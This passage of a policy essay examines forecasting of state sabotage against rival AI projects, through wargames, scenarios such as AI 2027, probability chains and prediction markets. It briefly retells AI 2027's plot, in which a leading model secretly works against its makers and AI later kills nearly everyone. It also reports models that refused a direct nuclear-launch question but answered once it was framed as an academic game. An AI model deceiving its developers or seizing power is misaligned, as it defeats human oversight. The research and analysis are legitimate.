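A better design would vary the unknown from one run to the next. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a classification of policy games that includes "alternative conditions" games, which run the same situation under different circumstances to see how decisions change. Smith and colleagues plan something similar for Robot Insurgency, with later runs in which players can identify the attacker quickly. The exercise that CNAS wants American officials to hold could use the same design for sabotage.

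Organisers would write one scenario in which a rival is close to automating its AI research, and run it many times. They would randomly assign each team a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that sabotage delays the rival long enough to matter. An invented intelligence chief would tell each team its figure and give every team the same estimates of cost and retaliation. If a team ordered sabotage, a random draw at the stated odds would decide the result, rather than a referee. After the decision, each team would write down the lowest chance of success at which it would have ordered sabotage. That number is the team's own value of *s\**, the threshold for attack.

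The results would let a forecaster keep her estimate of behaviour separate from her estimate of feasibility. The table uses invented numbers.

| Stated chance that sabotage works | Teams that order it | Forecaster's weight on this case now | Weight after new engineering evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 40% | 70% |
| 50% | 45% | 40% | 25% |
| 90% | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Overall chance of sabotage | | 40% | 26% |

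To get each overall figure, the forecaster multiplies the share of teams that order sabotage in each of the three cases by the weight on that case, then adds the results. When engineers learn more about how quickly a developer could recover, she changes the weights and keeps the behavioural data. With today's exercises she would have to start again, because she cannot tell what the players assumed.

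A second set of runs would vary what each side knows. Bargaining theory predicts a verified slowdown if both teams are told that sabotage has a 90% chance of success, and an attack if the trailing team is told 90% and the leading team 10%. A third version could give only the trailing team a figure and let it decide whether to reveal it, knowing that the leading team would then repair the weakness. It would be surprising and useful, whatever the true value of *s*, if players attacked when both had been told 90% or bargained when they had been told different figures.

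This takes more sessions than most groups run, but it is possible. Organisers would need about 40 teams in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, say, 30% of teams ordering sabotage in one setting and 60% in another. Three settings would take 120 teams, or 30 sessions if each session split 12 players into four separate teams. RAND ran 52 sessions in about a year. The versions with differing information would take longer because each game needs two teams. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* already pools 26 games, including Cyber Surprise. Because the scenarios differ in so many ways, pooling them can show which concerns recur, but not how changing one fact affects a decision.

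Real leaders also never receive a single figure like 50%. One agency tells them an operation is likely to succeed, while another calls it reckless. Some runs should therefore replace the figure with a range or with two advisers who disagree. If teams told "between 10% and 90%" acted like teams told 90%, uncertainty itself would be dangerous, but if they acted like teams told 10%, keeping rivals guessing would look safer than the bargaining argument suggests.

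### Language models as players

It is easy to run a scenario hundreds of times if AI plays every part. Keay and Peters (2026) did this for a nuclear crisis over Taiwan in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, first ran an exercise with 15 academics, officers, congressional staff and other experts. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 then played both sides in four versions of the crisis, 100 times each, with random changes in factors such as alliance cohesion and appetite for risk. In the baseline, the United States won 21% of the time. With a larger American arsenal of shorter-range nuclear weapons in the region, it won 35% of the time, and Chinese first use of nuclear weapons fell from about 15% to 10%.

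Its structure is close to the design above, but its findings are much weaker than the number of runs suggests. With 100 runs in each version, chance alone would produce a gap of five percentage points in Chinese first use more than a quarter of the time. The change in American victories is less likely to be due to chance. But the designers gave the model instructions that set out a theory of escalation, along with material from the human exercise, so its output partly repeated what they had given it, and more runs can't correct that.

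The few direct comparisons between language models and human players give mixed results. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), models and human participants faced the same geopolitical scenarios, and both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Mistral's model escalated most and Qwen least, with humans in the middle. In political decisions, most models, like the humans, preferred diplomacy and coordination. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which tests how frontier models lean on escalation and arms control, cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that found behavioural differences between human experts and models in simulated war games.

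Games with only AI players have often gone worse. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which eight AI "nations" started from either a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. Every model tested tended to build up arms and escalate suddenly, sometimes to nuclear use, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The researchers found no predictable pattern in when a model would escalate.

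Deadlines can greatly change how a model plays. *AI Arms and Influence* reports simulated nuclear crises scored on a scale where 1,000 means strategic nuclear war. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the median peak was 175 when the game had no fixed end and 900 when it had a deadline. Claude's stayed at about 850 either way. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of random accidents built into the game. Models sometimes became less aggressive, but they never accommodated the other side's demands. This matters for AI rivalry because the peaceful outcome in the bargaining model is a concession, so a player that never concedes would make every such crisis look harder to settle than it is.

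Details that should not matter also affect the result. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models on a crisis over Greenland, and all eight escalated more when the instructions emphasised coercion. Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, behaved differently from Western ones, but this reflects how companies trained them. There is no reason to think the difference matches how the Politburo makes decisions, so it does not justify casting Chinese models as Beijing in a game.

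*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests how the language of a prompt affects a model's decision in a nuclear crisis. Two invented countries, only one of them with nuclear weapons, are competing for a resource and have already been through nine rounds of escalation. Nine models each decide the tenth round, and only the language of the prompt varies. The paper's full title suggests asking in Japanese to avoid a strike recommendation. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, and took part only when the question was presented as a move in an academic game. An AI player's choice can therefore reflect its training on sensitive topics as much as its assessment of the crisis.

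Some groups mix human and AI players. In *Red Kraken*, a July 2026 exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, members of Congress played against an AI agent representing China. The agent first attacked the commercial logistics firms that the American military relies on. When the human side defended a broad range of targets, the agent attacked undefended AI software that forecasts demand and schedules cargo, and corrupted the information used for decisions. *Lessons from Human-AI Teaming in War Games* (2025) describes Snow Globe, a system in which people play open-ended war games alongside or against simulated characters. An AI opponent can surprise American players in ways that an American colleague might not, but its moves are no better evidence of what China would do.

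Models may be most useful for testing an exercise's design before people play it. Organisers could run the sabotage scenario with several models at every 5% step from 5% to 95%, in two or three languages and with and without a deadline. If most models changed their decision somewhere between 30% and 50%, the organisers could concentrate their human sessions around those values. If rewording the briefing moved the switching point from 20% to 70%, they would know to test the wording on people first.

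## Written scenarios and how to build them around the unknowns

Players in an exercise see only the crisis that the organisers wrote for them. A scenario writer can follow a crisis for years, including what happens after an attack fails, and can easily change one assumption and start again.

Published scenarios about advanced AI come in three main forms. A single storyline follows one chain of events month by month. This forces the writers to decide what each government does next and why, which is good for exposing steps that nobody had thought through. A set of contrasting futures describes several very different worlds, so that planners don't prepare only for the one they expect. A grid combines the possible values of a few unknowns and describes what would happen in each combination, which makes it better than a storyline for finding which unknowns change the forecast.

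### The story told in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, working out what would follow from the period before, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story splits into two endings in October 2027.

China is the trailing state. In 2026 in the story, its leader pulls the country's AI companies into one national effort and builds a protected computing zone at its largest nuclear power plant. Chinese spies think they can steal an American model, but perhaps only once, so the leadership must choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that may be harder to reach. They steal one in February 2027. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks on the Chinese project, but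 these do little immediate damage because 40% of China's AI computing is now inside the zone and cut off from outside networks. Both sides move military forces around Taiwan. By August the White House has asked the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres, and China's approaches about arms control have failed.

The two endings differ in how the Americans respond to evidence that their most advanced model is secretly working against its makers. In one, they keep racing. China, three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, but the US president refuses because the United States is winning. AI systems later kill nearly everyone. In the other, the Americans stop to fix the problem and lose their lead, then regain it because they have five times as much computing power. China considers war, but in July 2028 the two governments accept a treaty that their AI systems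 have negotiated.

*AI 2027* gives unusually specific figures for sabotage. In the second ending, American cyberattacks, together with China's precautions against them, slow the Chinese project by about 25% in December 2027 and by 40% two months later. A year's work would take 16 months at the first speed and 20 at the second. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated these figures themselves, and no public data could confirm them.

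Proponents of MAIM expect the trailing state to sabotage the leader. In this scenario both sides try sabotage, but the American project suffers less, and its advantage grows as its AI systems improve. China relies mainly on theft, diplomacy and vague threats of war. Neither government bombs the other's data centres in either ending. If the scenario is right that the leading state would be better at sabotage, the threat meant to restrain that state would weaken just as it pulled ahead.

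### How the story has held up

Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, has been checking the story against events. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its forecasters put real progress at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. They think the section on early 2026, about AI taking over programming work, was very accurate, but not the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up". As far as they know, the Chinese government has not merged its AI companies or made computing power an overriding priority. Their largest error was about public opinion, since the survey they had chosen showed no rise in attention to AI.

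So Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted the technology better than the politics. Two misses are not many, but they fit the way the story was made. The writers could extend trend lines for computing power and benchmark scores through 2026, but they had nothing comparable for the decisions of a Chinese leader.

The forecasters have since clarified that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. This makes the dates easier to interpret, but the forecast now leaves out how states would respond, so a reader can't use the dates to judge whether a rival will interfere.

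Changing one assumption in a scenario can matter as much as changing its dates. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with two American companies only a month behind the leader. A trailing state that wanted to stop American progress would then have to sabotage three projects, because stopping only the leader would gain it about a month.

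### The case against detailed stories

Adding detail to a scenario makes it more convincing but less likely to come true. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked a group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension alone. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

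This objection applies to *AI 2027*. Its account of how states behave requires at least six events: China centralises its AI research, China steals a leading model, the US responds with cyberattacks, the attacks mostly fail, China seeks a treaty, and the US rejects it. If each step had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 12%. A reader who finishes the story thinking it more likely than not has made the same mistake as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters.

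Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was predictive accuracy, so they can only partly rely on the usual defence that a scenario tests plans and doesn't predict anything. They did call their story one of many possible futures and compared the work to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. They also argued that concrete predictions let people check later who was right, and the passage about China was concrete enough for people to see that it was wrong.

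The reply better fits the AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026). It describes a future the project recommends, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Lawfare calls this approach of testing a policy by writing out in detail how it would work "scenario scrutiny". The plan depends on what the project calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can destroy the other's AI computing if the deal breaks down. For example, Chinese data centres would be in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. In the threshold model, the plan deliberately raises *s*, the chance that sabotage works, for both sides.

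Because the plan is so specific, critics could say where they thought it would break.

- Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that deliberately exposed data centres would be valuable hostages that invite seizure, pre-emption or destruction during a false alarm. Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike do not create the same pressure to act quickly.
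- *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has plenty of detail about how regulators would bind companies, but almost none about how the two governments would negotiate what to allow, short of destroying each other's chips.
- Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed after some years, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than one without a deal. It regards mutually assured compute destruction as the remedy for that problem, so the feature that alarms Friedman is the one Forethought thinks the plan needs.

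Few people would have found these problems in a one-page proposal for a verified slowdown, and this seems the best argument for writing detailed scenarios.

A persuasive story can also influence the events it describes. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, millions of people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance. If a vivid story leads officials to expect a decisive Chinese or American lead, they will raise *p*, their estimate of the chance of being dominated, without any new evidence about their rival.

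### Sets of contrasting futures

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four trajectories that differ in how governments respond, which makes it unusually relevant to forecasting state behaviour. It also rates each trajectory's risks.

| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to halt dangerous AI together, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
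| The US government races for control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Governments leave companies mostly alone | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

MIRI, which published it, favours a halt, and the ratings are its own judgements. They are still useful on sabotage, which MIRI expects to slow AI development and so reduce the risk of losing control, but with a high risk of war. MIRI also doubts that governments can leave companies alone for long, because it expects governments to want more control once AI matters to their armed forces.

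The agenda leaves open most of what a forecaster would need to know about the sabotage trajectory. Its open questions include whether security at AI projects will stay within the narrow range that a standoff based on sabotage needs, which methods states might use, how well they would work, and whether they would provoke something worse. They also include how long a country would take to make its own chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI ability from different starting points, which would show how much delay each act of sabotage causes. Finally, it is unclear what could turn the standoff into a verified agreement, though the agenda suggests credible promises of non-aggression or shared benefits. This matters for forecasting because if the standoff broke down, states would have to move to one of the other trajectories, and the agenda gives reasons to fear two of them.

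A Canadian group began with the technology instead. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation and Canada's Privy Council Office brought about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives to Ottawa for a one-day workshop. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the grid they used, which combines five possible paths for AI ability by 2030, from a stall to superintelligence, with two levels of human control over AI and three possible numbers of leading developers. The workshop studied five of the 30 combinations, chosen mostly because they were extreme and neglected.

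Participants worried most about an attack when they imagined a single superintelligence under American control. Some expected rivals to be tempted to disrupt it early through first strikes. Several named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, possibly started by an adversary trying to act before the gap in power grew too large. They also thought a state might attack over a superintelligence that did not exist, because "the perception is the most important thing". Another participant suggested that the leading state might pretend to destroy its system under an agreement and carry on in secret. When the workshop imagined China as the only owner, some called it the worst thing that could happen, and participants found no benefits. They were mostly thinking about Canada's interests, so this is better evidence of how an American ally might react than of what Beijing or Washington would do.

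The workshop's grid is less helpful on sabotage. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity among the many variables they left out for simplicity. They also skipped the combinations in which AI reaches only human level by 2030, because they expect that stage to be brief and unstable. But a trailing state trying to prevent a rival's superintelligence would probably have to act during that stage. Adding sabotage feasibility as a variable with just two levels would have doubled the grid to 60 combinations, so the choice of variables matters.

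Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* divides its scenarios along two other axes: whether AI leads to superintelligence or its abilities stay uneven and eventually hit limits, and whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough. Those axes suit a government deciding how much to spend on frontier AI, because a narrow lead could justify enormous spending only if it might be decisive.

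### A grid built around sabotage

A grid for forecasting sabotage should use the unknowns that would change a government's decision. The grid below uses two: whether the trailing state's leaders believe that a rival's superintelligence is near and would be decisive, and whether they think sabotage is feasible. It uses the leaders' own estimate of feasibility because they will act on it even if it is wrong. "High" feasibility means a high enough chance of success to justify an attempt. For a cheap covert operation, that might be one in ten or less.

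| Belief that superintelligence is near and decisive | Trailing state's estimate of feasibility | Likely responses | Sign that events are heading there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Low | Commercial competition, routine spying, talks about accidents | State money keeps going mainly to factories, robots and everyday uses of AI |
| Weak | High | Much the same, with quiet efforts to gain access to the rival's projects and keep it | Investigators repeatedly find foreign intruders at AI companies who have stolen little |
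| Strong | Low | A crash programme, theft, stronger nuclear forces, requests for a treaty | The state merges its AI companies and moves their computing to protected sites |
| Strong | High | Warnings and demands for inspections, then sabotage if talks fail | Officials name a specific step, such as fully automated AI research, that they will not accept |

The conduct of both governments in 2026 fits the weak-belief rows. Outsiders would struggle to tell those two rows apart, because a state with good access to its rival's projects has strong reason to hide it. Independent audits of AI companies' security would help, since poor defences make a high estimate more plausible.

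The signs in the strong-belief rows can mislead too. A government might merge its AI companies to save money, or name a red line to please voters. A single sign should change a forecast only a little. But a merger, a move to protected sites and a sudden request for a treaty, all within a few months, would be hard to explain unless the leaders were alarmed.

*AI 2027* fits the row with strong belief and low feasibility quite closely. China centralises its AI research, steals an American model, asks for a treaty and threatens war, while American defences keep improving. The first strike feared at the Ottawa workshop and MIRI's sabotage trajectory belong in the row where both are high. Authors have written much less about leaders who could sabotage a rival's project but see no reason to. A single intelligence briefing could make that situation the most dangerous in the grid, because belief can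 change in a week, while protecting a large AI project takes much longer.

The grid so far assumes that the leading state and its rival agree on feasibility. Letting them disagree adds a third dimension and doubles the combinations to eight. If the trailing state's belief is weak, it has no motive to attack, so its behaviour hardly changes. Both forecasts change where its belief is strong.

- The trailing state thinks sabotage would work, and the leading state thinks it would fail. The leader treats the warnings as a bluff and keeps going. The forecast changes from a tense bargain to sabotage. The sign to watch for is a leading state that publicly dismisses a red line and does not slow down.
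- The trailing state thinks sabotage would fail, and the leading state thinks it would work. The leader may offer inspections or a slowdown that its rival had no means of forcing, or rush to protect its projects. The forecast changes from a race to either a deal or a burst of fortification. The trailing state could misread that fortification as proof that superintelligence is very close.

The eight combinations therefore produce about five distinct forecasts, one for all the weak-belief cases and four for the others. A forecaster with little time should first try to find out what the trailing state's leaders believe. If they are alarmed, the forecaster should next find out whether the two governments agree about sabotage, because that can determine whether the result is a negotiation or an attack.

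### Measures that hold up in every cell

Planners who can't tell which cell they are in can still look for a measure that does tolerably well in all of them. Researchers at RAND developed a method for this, called robust decision making, which planners have used for problems such as long-term water supply. Planners test each option against many futures rather than optimising for the most likely one. They look for the conditions in which an option fails badly, then repair or replace that option.

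One common measure is regret, the gap between how an option turns out and how the best available option would have turned out in the same future. Suppose an adviser to the leading state is comparing three options. The table shows invented losses for each, so lower numbers are better.

| Option | Weak belief, low feasibility | Weak belief, high feasibility | Strong belief, low feasibility | Strong belief, high feasibility | Largest regret |
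|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 50 |
| Negotiate a verified slowdown now | 25 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Protect AI projects early | 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 15 |

Carrying on is best if the rival isn't worried, because it loses nothing, but disastrous if the rival is alarmed and able to attack. In that case it loses 60, while a slowdown would have lost 10, so its regret is 50. The slowdown is best when belief is strong, but gives up progress for little benefit when belief is weak. Early protection is never the best option, but its largest regret is only 15, so the adviser would choose it. If she were already confident that the rival was alarmed, she would choose the slowdown.

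Next she looks for what would make protection a bad choice. It has the lowest maximum regret as long as its loss in the last cell stays below 35. The loss could easily go higher if the work were half finished when the rival became alarmed, because the rival would see its chance to attack disappearing. She could repair the plan by adding a trigger. If officials in the trailing state start naming red lines before the work is complete, her government would pause construction and offer talks on a slowdown.

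Cass-Beggs and da Mota make a similar distinction between "no regrets" measures, which help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Their no-regrets measures include monitoring AI incidents, hardening digital systems against attack and building a shared understanding of AI risks with rival powers. Their necessary bets include agreeing protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", for a world in which AGI does not yet exist but a breakthrough could come at any time. They recommend starting on both kinds at once, because a government may have no time to prepare later.

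This advice is sound for bets that are harmless if the expected future never arrives, such as emergency plans for a long internet shutdown. It is riskier for sabotage protocols. If the other government isn't worried yet, a proposal to agree on rules for attacking each other's AI projects could convince it that the danger is real. A planner using the grid would notice this when she scored the proposal in the weak-belief cells, and might keep it as a draft until the signs of alarm appeared.

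## Probability estimates and the record of political forecasting

A government deciding how much to spend on protecting its laboratories needs to know how likely each cell of the scenario grid is. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney put the likelihood of MAIM, the standoff built on threats of sabotage, at about 25%. He had co-written one of the first sceptical replies to MAIM that spring, so this is not an advocate's estimate.

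### Delaney's chain of estimates

Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China trails, and multiplies three probabilities.

| Step | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | China expects that if the United States alone had superintelligence, the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power | 70% |
| Attack | Given that fear, Chinese attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
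| Retreat | Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 gives about 25%. He expects Chinese leaders to understand AI much better in the coming years, but thinks they may still struggle to take talk of a decisive advantage seriously. He finds the logic of attacking strong, but thinks a cautious bureaucracy would find it hard to act on. As for an American retreat, he thinks voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, and that Washington could present a slowdown as its own safety decision. But China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Washington might think a new threat was a bluff.

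Small changes to these numbers matter a lot when they all go the same way. If each is 20 points too high, the result should be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8%. If each is 20 points too low, it should be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 58%. Changing only one by 20 points moves the result by seven or eight points. Errors in the same direction are quite likely, because someone who underestimates how alarming an intelligence explosion would look to the Chinese government will probably set the probabilities of both fear and attack too low.

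The steps also affect each other. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, but treats the steps as largely independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American leaders are equally likely to be yielding or stubborn, and that China can tell which. If they are yielding, Chinese attacks cause the delay 90% of the time and the United States backs down 90% of the time. If they are stubborn, both figures are 30%. Each figure averages 60%, as in Delaney's chain, but the chance of both happening is 45% instead of the 36% implied by independence, and the overall estimate rises from 25% to about 32%.

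A bigger difficulty is that the attack step combines China's willingness to attack with its ability to cause a six-month delay. Delaney's 60% could mean that China has a 95% chance of attacking and a 63% chance of succeeding if it does, or a 65% chance of attacking and a 92% chance of succeeding. Both give an overall estimate of 25%, but the chance that China attacks and fails is about 25% in the first case and about 4% in the second. A failed attack leaves two nuclear powers in a crisis with the American project still running, so an American president would want to know which case applied. A 92% success rate is hard to believe, because a developer could probably recover quickly from a single attack.

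Delaney gives a 25% chance that this sequence of events slows AI by at least six months, but the chance is higher by his own figures. He includes the delay in the attack step, so the chance of fear and attack together, 42%, already covers it. The last step adds only that the United States gives in. The sequence also leaves out the outcome MAIM's proponents would like best, in which the threat works and nobody attacks. It leaves out Russia, which he thinks may have more reason to attack than China because it cannot compete in AI. The estimate also has no deadline, so nobody could ever score it.

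### How accurate political forecasts have been

Between the mid-1980s and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. As a group they did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules that projected recent trends forward. Those who explained most events with one big idea did worst, especially on long-range questions in their own field. Accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Many forecasts about superintelligence are long-range ones by specialists with one big idea, such as the intelligence explosion or the nuclear peace.

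Later results were better. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a tournament with several hundred questions about world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and called the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, so it provides little evidence about how well people can forecast five years ahead.

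Forecasting tournaments need many questions because one result is weak evidence of skill. Organisers commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 25% scores 0.06 if it doesn't happen and 0.56 if it does. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so a bad score on one question may be bad luck. If events a forecaster rates at 25% really happen 40% of the time, a researcher needs about 70 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error.

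Someone who forecasts elections and interest rates can collect 70 results in a year or two. The closest cases for forecasting how governments will respond when superintelligence appears near are the seven nuclear ones, and several of those are related. A good record on elections is a reason to trust a forecaster's habits, such as starting from base rates and updating in small steps, but those habits may not suit this question.

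Probability estimates have worked badly for AI so far. From 2021 to 2023 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of scores on AI benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. By the second year machine learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' estimates were still too low. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives this as an example of forecasters underestimating how fast AI advances.

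Some specialists regard these misses as one large error repeated many times, since all AI abilities rise together. Others suspect that starting from base rates, the best method in other fields, is less accurate for AI than reasoning from a theory such as scaling laws. If they are right, Delaney's chain needs two kinds of forecaster. It depends on how soon American AI will look decisive, and superforecasters have a poor record on AI questions. It also depends on whether a nuclear power would attack, and AI researchers have almost no record on political questions.

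### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with people on ordinary forecasting questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. ForecastBench combines questions generated automatically from data such as share prices with questions taken from prediction platforms. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

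Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's team and sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated. The institute had acknowledged that its comparison grows less reliable with time. Wilson (2026) reported a fairer test on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Ten professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

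The claim of rough equality on short questions looks sound, but that equality probably depends on information that would be missing for questions about sabotage. Platforms give AI systems a market price on many questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and found that none beat the price it was given after he adjusted for the number of tests. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market and relied heavily on it. For a question about covert attacks on laboratories, an AI system has no busy market to copy and few news reports to read.

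Astral Codex Ten lists other weak points after conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute. About a year ago the institute found AI systems significantly worse at questions of the form "if this happens, will that happen?", and researchers there think the systems are still behind top superforecasters. Nobody has good evidence on how well AI systems forecast over decades. Asking a system to assume that superintelligence is close doesn't help much either, because the system raises its estimates on every AI question without working out the consequences. AI forecasters are therefore least proven on the kinds of questions involved in predicting how governments will respond when superintelligence appears near.

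### What people are forecasting now

Forecasting platforms have several questions similar to this one. Most of their latest forecasts date from spring and early summer 2026, before Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

Three questions about attacks are on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money.

- Manifold's *Will any data center be attacked to oppose AI development by 2030?* stood at 89% in April 2026. A foiled attack counts, and the attacker can be a lone activist, so the figure says almost nothing about states.
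- Manifold's *Will we actually see someone bomb an AI datacenter before 2027?* stood at 7% in June. It excludes cyberattacks and covers only sites that are mainly or publicly known as AI data centres, so it might not have counted strikes like Iran's on Amazon's general cloud buildings. Only a handful of people had bet.
- Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* stood at 59% in September 2025, with about ten traders. It copies a Metaculus question on whether a state will commit or threaten aggression against another before 2030 "explicitly" because of its AI advances. A threat in a speech could count. Covert sabotage that no one explains would not, and the United Nations definition of aggression, which the question uses, concerns armed force.

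Figures of 7%, 59% and 89% would each be misleading as the chance of an attack over AI. None covers the case that matters most for MAIM, a state secretly damaging a rival's project, because question writers need an outcome they can check. Heavily traded markets have the same gap. By 21 November traders had put about $2.9 million into a Polymarket contract on a two-week pause in American strikes on Iran, according to The Rio Times' *Iran Ceasefire Odds Rise to 84.5%* (2026), but its rules exclude cyber operations, ground raids and missiles that Iran intercepts.

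On 4 June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree to limit frontier AI development before 2029. A broader question, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), also counts treaties that only monitor AI. In July 2025, its forecasters gave a 19% chance of such a treaty by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Both questions count any qualifying deal, whether or not one side accepted it because it feared sabotage, so a rise in either figure would not show that MAIM was working.

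Estimates of government control over AI companies vary more. On 4 June, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) gave a 23% chance that the US government would control an AI company or project before 2029, up from 20% in October 2025. On Kalshi, a real-money exchange, a similar contract for "operational control" before 2030 traded at 37% on 18 March, according to PredictMarketCap (2026). The later deadline explains only part of the gap, since at a constant yearly rate the extra year would raise the Metaculus figure to about 30%. The Kalshi price also fell from 43% to 34% on 16 April and returned to 43% two days later. Octagon AI, which tracks such contracts, found nothing to explain the change, which suggests an error of several points either way. Taking over one small project might satisfy the wording, but the NSA's request that OpenAI and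 Anthropic pause some research would not, although Beijing might find the request more alarming than such a takeover.

Expert panels allow longer and more careful questions. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, published by IAPS, the think tank that also published Delaney's essay, reports on a workshop about whether a project led by the US government would build the first AI system at a very advanced level, if that happens in the United States by 2035. Professional forecasters gave an average probability of 28%, and subject specialists gave 40%. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the right answer, which on average ran from 11% to 61%. This 50-point range is as wide as the spread in Delaney's estimate when each of his numbers moves by 20 points, even though the workshop's question involves no foreign decision-makers or secret weapons.

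Brandt and Segal surveyed 350 foreign policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations about who will have frontier AI by 2035 and how the world will govern it then. The experts disagreed on almost everything except that nobody is prepared. An average would hide that disagreement, so a government using the survey would do better to look at the spread of answers.

### Conditional forecasts

A forecaster who gives sabotage a low probability may doubt that states would attack, or may only doubt that superintelligence is close. A conditional forecast separates these doubts by asking how likely an event is if something else happens first. For example, if an AI company automates nearly all of its research before 2029, how likely is a foreign state to attack its facilities within six months?

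In an invented example, forecasters put the overall chance of an attack before 2029 at 8%. They also think there is a 40% chance that a company will have automated its research by then, and only a 2% chance of an attack if none has. The 60% of cases without automation contribute 0.6 × 0.02, or 1.2 percentage points, to the 8%. The other 6.8 points must come from the 40% of cases with automation, so the chance of an attack in those cases is 0.068 / 0.4, or 17%. A government would want the 17% estimate when it learned that a company had automated its research.

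Platforms score a conditional forecast only if the condition comes true. That makes people less keen to answer, since most of their work may go unscored. Few people have answered the existing examples. On Metaculus, 12 forecasters gave a 10% chance that an attack would destroy Taiwanese chip wafers if China launched a cyberattack on Taiwan's electricity grid by 2030, and 1.1% if it did not.

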